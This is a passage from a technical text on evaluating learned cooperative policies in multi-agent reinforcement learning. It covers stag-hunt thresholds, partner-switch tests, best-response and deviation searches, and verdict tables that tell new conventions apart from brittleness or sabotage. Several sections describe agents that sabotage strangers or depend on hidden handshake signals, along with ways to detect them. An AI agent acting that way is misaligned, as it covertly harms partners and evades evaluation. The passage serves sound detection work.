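A policy can have low retention and still be part of an equilibrium. Gonzales and colleagues also used a stag hunt on a grid, where each hunter earns 4 if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter earns nothing, and hunting hare always earns 2. Noise reduced the returns of policies that hunted stag much more than those of policies that hunted hare, although both outcomes are equilibria. In the one-step version, if the partner switches to hare with probability δ, a stag hunter earns 4(1 − δ) on average and a hare hunter still earns 2. At δ = 0.3, the stag hunter retains 70% and the hare hunter 100%,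 but the stag hunter still earns more, 2.8 against 2. Laboratories should therefore report returns as well as retention.

Enough noise can make it right to abandon a good convention. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, give the threshold for a stag hunt in which two stag hunters earn r_c each, a hare hunter earns r_h and a lone stag hunter earns r_s. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner hunts stag with a probability of at least

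p* = (r_h − r_s)/(r_c − r_s)

Suppose hunting stag pays 5 if the partner also hunts stag and −5 if the partner doesn't, while hunting hare always pays 2. Stag is then the better choice only if the partner hunts stag more than 70% of the time (p* = 0.7). If the partner hunts hare by mistake 20% of the time, stag earns 3 on average and remains the better choice. At 40%, stag earns only 1 on average, so a learner that switches to hare is responding correctly.

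The paper's experiments are weaker evidence. Ganguly and colleagues argue that cooperation collapses irreversibly under standard risk-neutral learning once noise crosses the threshold. But in their test with 40% partner noise, risk-neutral agents still hunted stag more than 90% of the time, while risk-averse agents fell to about 50%. They also call the same parameter value risk-seeking in one experiment and risk-averse in another. For the stag hunt above, they report that their method lowers the threshold from 0.70 to 0.58, but their formula gives 0.68. The threshold p* follows from the payoffs and does not depend on these results.

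Training with imperfect partners can make policies less fragile. In the strategic risk aversion paper, each agent trains against an adversary that alters its partner's behaviour and is penalised for straying from what the partner actually does. An idle cook then risks losing the worker it depends on. With this method, called SRPO, both cooks contributed and cross-play scores stayed close to training scores. Each cook's reward included private deductions, so this was not a pure common-payoff game, and the result may not carry over to other kitchens.

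The same paper reports an experiment with language models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Two models answered grade-school maths problems over three rounds, and each saw both earlier answers before revising its own. In all six pairings of different models, the share of problems that both models got right was higher with SRPO training than with independent PPO, by 3% to 19% in relative terms. Models trained with SRPO also did better with an untuned partner, and in one case accuracy rose from 58.7% to 67.1%. The results tables give no error bars.

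An untuned partner makes mistakes at its own rate, so this experiment doesn't show how performance changes as errors become more common. A stricter test would replace the partner's answers with wrong ones at chosen rates and measure each model's accuracy without a partner as a control. A drop below that accuracy would show that the model follows bad advice, which is a weakness but not a convention.

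Random noise is also a poor substitute for an unfamiliar partner, because it hardly ever reproduces a habit that takes several unusual actions in a row. A policy could therefore handle noise well and still fail with a partner that has such a habit.

### Switching partners during a game

Switching partners mid-game puts the candidate in states that a stranger produces. The candidate plays the first 100 steps with the old policy, and then a copy of the candidate replaces the old policy. Sarkar and colleagues use similar switches in mixed-play to discourage sabotage during training, but here both policies stay frozen. If the policies have memory, the copy first has to process the old policy's observations and actions so that its memory matches the game.

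Over the last 300 steps of an ordinary game, the candidate and its copy earn 150 points. After the switch, they earn 40. Two copies of the old policy earn 136 from the same states, so a high score is possible there, and the candidate plays badly even with its usual partner. A clash with the stranger's plan cannot explain this failure, because the stranger is no longer playing.

The reverse switch helps detect handshakes. The candidate's copy makes the opening moves, and the old policy takes over at step 100. If the candidate needed only an early signal, it should cooperate after the switch. In the example, the team earns 12 points over the last 300 steps, so the need for a single early signal does not explain the failure. The candidate could still be checking for a signal that its partner has to repeat.

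The next table gives the result to expect when only one explanation applies:

| Explanation | Relabelled old policy | Harmful actions with strangers | Own copy after errors or noise | Own copy in a stranger's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor training | Low score | No clear pattern | Low score even without errors | Low score |
| Unfamiliar states | Match possible, but brittleness may hide it | Usual rate | Slow recovery if the error leads somewhere new | Low score |
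| Sabotage | Usually no match | Raised, if the harm is obvious | Recovery unless the error breaks a handshake | Low score if the failed handshake is still visible |
| Relabelled old convention | Match | Usual rate | Recovery | Recovery |
| Different stable convention | No match | Usual rate | Recovery | Recovery |

### Letting the old partner learn

The next test is to train the old policy with the frozen candidate for a limited number of episodes and count how many it takes for their score to reach, say, 90% of the candidate's self-play score. One control replaces the old policy with an untrained partner that has the same learning settings. Another trains the old policy with a policy from a separate self-play run.

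This test changes the old policy's network, so it differs from Bard and colleagues' ad hoc challenge for Hanabi, in which a player has only a few games with unknown partners. The test is also a poor measure of how different two plans are. If the old policy needs to change one action to complete a handshake, but tries the right action in only one game in a thousand, it will need about a thousand games to get the benefit once. A plan that needs many changes could be learned faster if each change earns some reward.

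The shape of the learning curve is more useful than the speed of learning. A sudden jump suggests a missing signal, while a gradual rise suggests many small adjustments. But a real convention can also produce a jump if partial cooperation earns nothing, as in the driving game.

In the example, the old policy's score rises gradually to 180 over 4,000 episodes, while an untrained partner takes 9,000 to reach that score. The adapted policy scores only 35 with the original old policy. The old and new plans may be incompatible, or the network may have forgotten the old one. Training a partner with both policies at once, as the common-response measure V requires, would distinguish these possibilities.

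### Training a new partner from scratch

The adapted partner may still carry habits from its earlier training, so the laboratory also trains a new partner x from scratch. The candidate c stays frozen, and x learns only from the game's reward. Lanctot and colleagues point out that when the other players are fixed, searching for a best response becomes a form of single-agent problem, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can do it.

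This test compares J(x, c), the score x gets with the candidate c, with the candidate's self-play score, J(c, c). If x scores clearly higher, c is not a best response to itself, so two copies of c are not an equilibrium. If x scores about the same, another player can learn the candidate's role. If x scores lower, either x was not trained well enough or the candidate requires a signal that is hard to find.

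Training partners for the frozen old policy with the same settings shows whether the algorithm can produce a good partner for a fixed policy. The training needs several seeds, and the laboratory should evaluate the best partner again on new games. In the example, the best new partner scores 201 with the candidate, and a new partner trained for the old policy scores 199 with it.

This result rules out the possibility that the candidate's good score depends on one peculiar partner. It doesn't rule out brittleness, because x can learn to keep the candidate in familiar states, or a handshake, because x can learn the signal.

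The amount of training needed is also informative, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out for competitive games in *Approximate Exploitability*. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns can both be beaten every time, but learning to beat the strong one takes much more training. In a cooperative game, a long flat stretch before the score rises would be a reason to look for a handshake.

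### Searching for a profitable deviation

The laboratory then freezes x and searches for a policy that does better with x than the candidate does. The deviation gain is

G = max over a of [J(a, x)] − J(c, x)

For a Nash equilibrium, this must be zero, and so must the gain that x could make by changing its own policy. NashConv is the sum of the gains over all players. With a shared reward it is

NashConv(c, x) = [max over a of J(a, x) − J(c, x)] + [max over y of J(c, y) − J(c, x)]

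Timbers and colleagues study two-player zero-sum games, where the players' current scores cancel out of the formula. With a shared reward they don't cancel, so the formula has to subtract J(c, x) for each player. *ApproxED* (2023), which looks for approximate equilibria in continuous games, also measures how much players can gain by changing only their own strategy.

A learned response gives only a lower bound on the gain, because the search may have missed a better one. Timbers and colleagues measured how much their method missed in games where they could calculate the exact value. In Leduc poker, a very small poker game, neural networks recovered 86% of the exact value for a policy that played at random and 93% for a trained one.

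In a much larger poker game, the learned method found 69% of the exact value for a policy that always calls, while a search designed for poker found 99%. For a random policy, the learned method found 99% and the poker search found 65%. Running two different searches is therefore much safer than running one for longer.

Some searches do not need a full training run. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes SPARTA, which simulates each available action at a decision and assumes that all players follow their existing policies afterwards. SPARTA can miss a deviation that helps only after several coordinated changes. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) describes a search that trains a changed policy for the next three moves in Hanabi and adopts the new policy only if it beats the original by more than 0.05 points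 over 10,000 evaluations. This search outperformed SPARTA in normal Hanabi, but took 88 seconds per move instead of 4.

To test whether the search is good enough, the laboratory could alter the old policy so that it wastes one delivery per game, then check whether the search recovers the lost 20 points. In the example, it recovers 17. With the candidate, the largest gain it finds is 3 points, with a standard error of 2, so there is no clear sign of a profitable deviation.

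A handshake policy can pass this test too, but sabotage that lowers reward with every partner will fail it. Lauffer and colleagues instead use rational attacks to find partners with whom the candidate does badly.

| Explanation | Old policy learns | New partner learns | Candidate's deviation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor training | Score may rise above the candidate's self-play score | May do better than the candidate's copy | Often positive |
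| Unfamiliar states | Often a quick rise, by avoiding states the candidate handles badly | Matches the copy | Near zero |
| Sabotage | Sudden rise once it finds the signal | Matches the copy, perhaps after a long delay | Near zero with a handshake, positive if the harm also costs reward with x |
| Relabelled old convention | Often a slow rise | Matches the copy | Near zero |
| Different stable convention | Often a slow rise | Matches the copy | Near zero |

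### Removing the diversity term

The remaining tests change the candidate itself. If a diversity term shaped it, the laboratory can set the term's weight to zero and continue training. In CoMeDi, this means setting α, the weight of the cross-play penalty, to zero. Setting β, the weight of mixed-play, to zero as well leaves only self-play, while keeping β above zero also trains the candidate in states it reaches with an earlier policy. The choice of β therefore determines what the test can detect.

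With both weights at zero, the laboratory pairs the continued candidate with a frozen copy of the original. If the two still score well together, the plan has survived. To see how much policies drift anyway, the laboratory should also train two others for the same number of steps: another copy of the candidate with the diversity term in place, and the old policy.

If the plan disappears, the diversity term may have been sustaining it. Heavy exploration can also drive learners out of a strict equilibrium, so exploration should stay low. If the plan survives, learners have no strong reason to leave it in ordinary play, but a handshake could survive too, because self-play does not change off-path behaviour. In the example, the continued candidate scores 199 with its original version and 11 with the old policy, so the continued training has changed almost nothing.

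A second version of the test starts some episodes from states that the candidate reached with the old policy. This applies state augmentation to an existing policy instead of training a new one. It can repair both brittleness and sabotage, although a fully trained saboteur may not change.

After this training, the candidate and its copy earn 141 points when they start from the old policy's states, up from 40. The repaired candidate still scores 196 with the original candidate, so it has kept its plan. It scores 30 with the old policy, up from 10. The training has removed most of the brittleness, but the candidate and the old policy still cannot work together.

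Before concluding that the convention is new, the laboratory repeats the relabelling check, because brittleness could have spoiled the first one. It pairs the repaired candidate with the mirror image of the old policy again, and the score rises from 14 to 184. The old policy sends both cooks clockwise around the counter, while the candidate sends them anticlockwise. The candidate therefore follows a relabelled version of the old convention, and its brittleness had hidden the match.

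V would not have revealed this. Suppose the best single partner for both the old policy and the repaired candidate averages 165, while separate best responses average 200. V is the difference, 35, so the two plans conflict, like driving on the left and driving on the right. Brittleness can also make V positive, so it is better to measure V after the repair.

Repeating the candidate's training with new seeds takes the most compute. Comparisons between the resulting policies should allow for relabelling. Disagreement between seeds does not rule out a real convention, because a rare convention can appear in only one run.

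| Explanation | Continued self-play without the diversity term | Continued training in a stranger's states | Agreement between new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor training | Self-play score rises | Self-play score rises | Usually poor |
| Unfamiliar states | Little change | Score with the old policy rises | Often poor |
| Sabotage | A handshake usually survives, but sabotage that costs self-play reward disappears | Score with the old policy usually rises | Poor if each run has its own handshake |
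| Relabelled old convention | Plan usually survives | Score with the old policy may stay low | Better after relabelling |
| Different stable convention | Plan usually survives | Score with the old policy may stay low | Good, or several groups that agree internally |

### From results to a verdict

One result is rarely enough to separate the explanations. Even if the candidate scores higher with the old policy after further training, it may only have learned a second convention, so the laboratory should also estimate V for the original policies.

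A candidate may fit more than one row of the next table. The candidate in the example fits two, because it was brittle and also followed a relabelled convention.

| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The self-play score is low, or the search finds a clearly profitable deviation | Poor training, or sabotage that costs reward even with the usual partner |
| Harmful actions are common only with strangers, or the candidate cooperates with a stranger once its own copy has made the opening moves | Sabotage |
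| Harmful actions are at their usual rate, the candidate and its copy fail in a stranger's states, and V is near zero | Unfamiliar states |
| No profitable deviation appears, and the candidate works with a relabelled old policy before or after repair | Relabelled old convention |
| No profitable deviation appears, the candidate copes with a stranger's states, no relabelled old policy matches it, V is clearly positive and the plan survives without the diversity term | Different stable convention, new compared with the policies tested |
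| The candidate and its copy still fail in a stranger's states after further training there | Undecided, because brittleness or sabotage may be hiding a relabelled match |
| The search misses a planted flaw, or new partners for the old policy also fail to learn | Undecided until the laboratory has a better search |
| The candidate passes every test, but the range of plausible values for V includes zero | Undecided between a different convention and a compatible plan |
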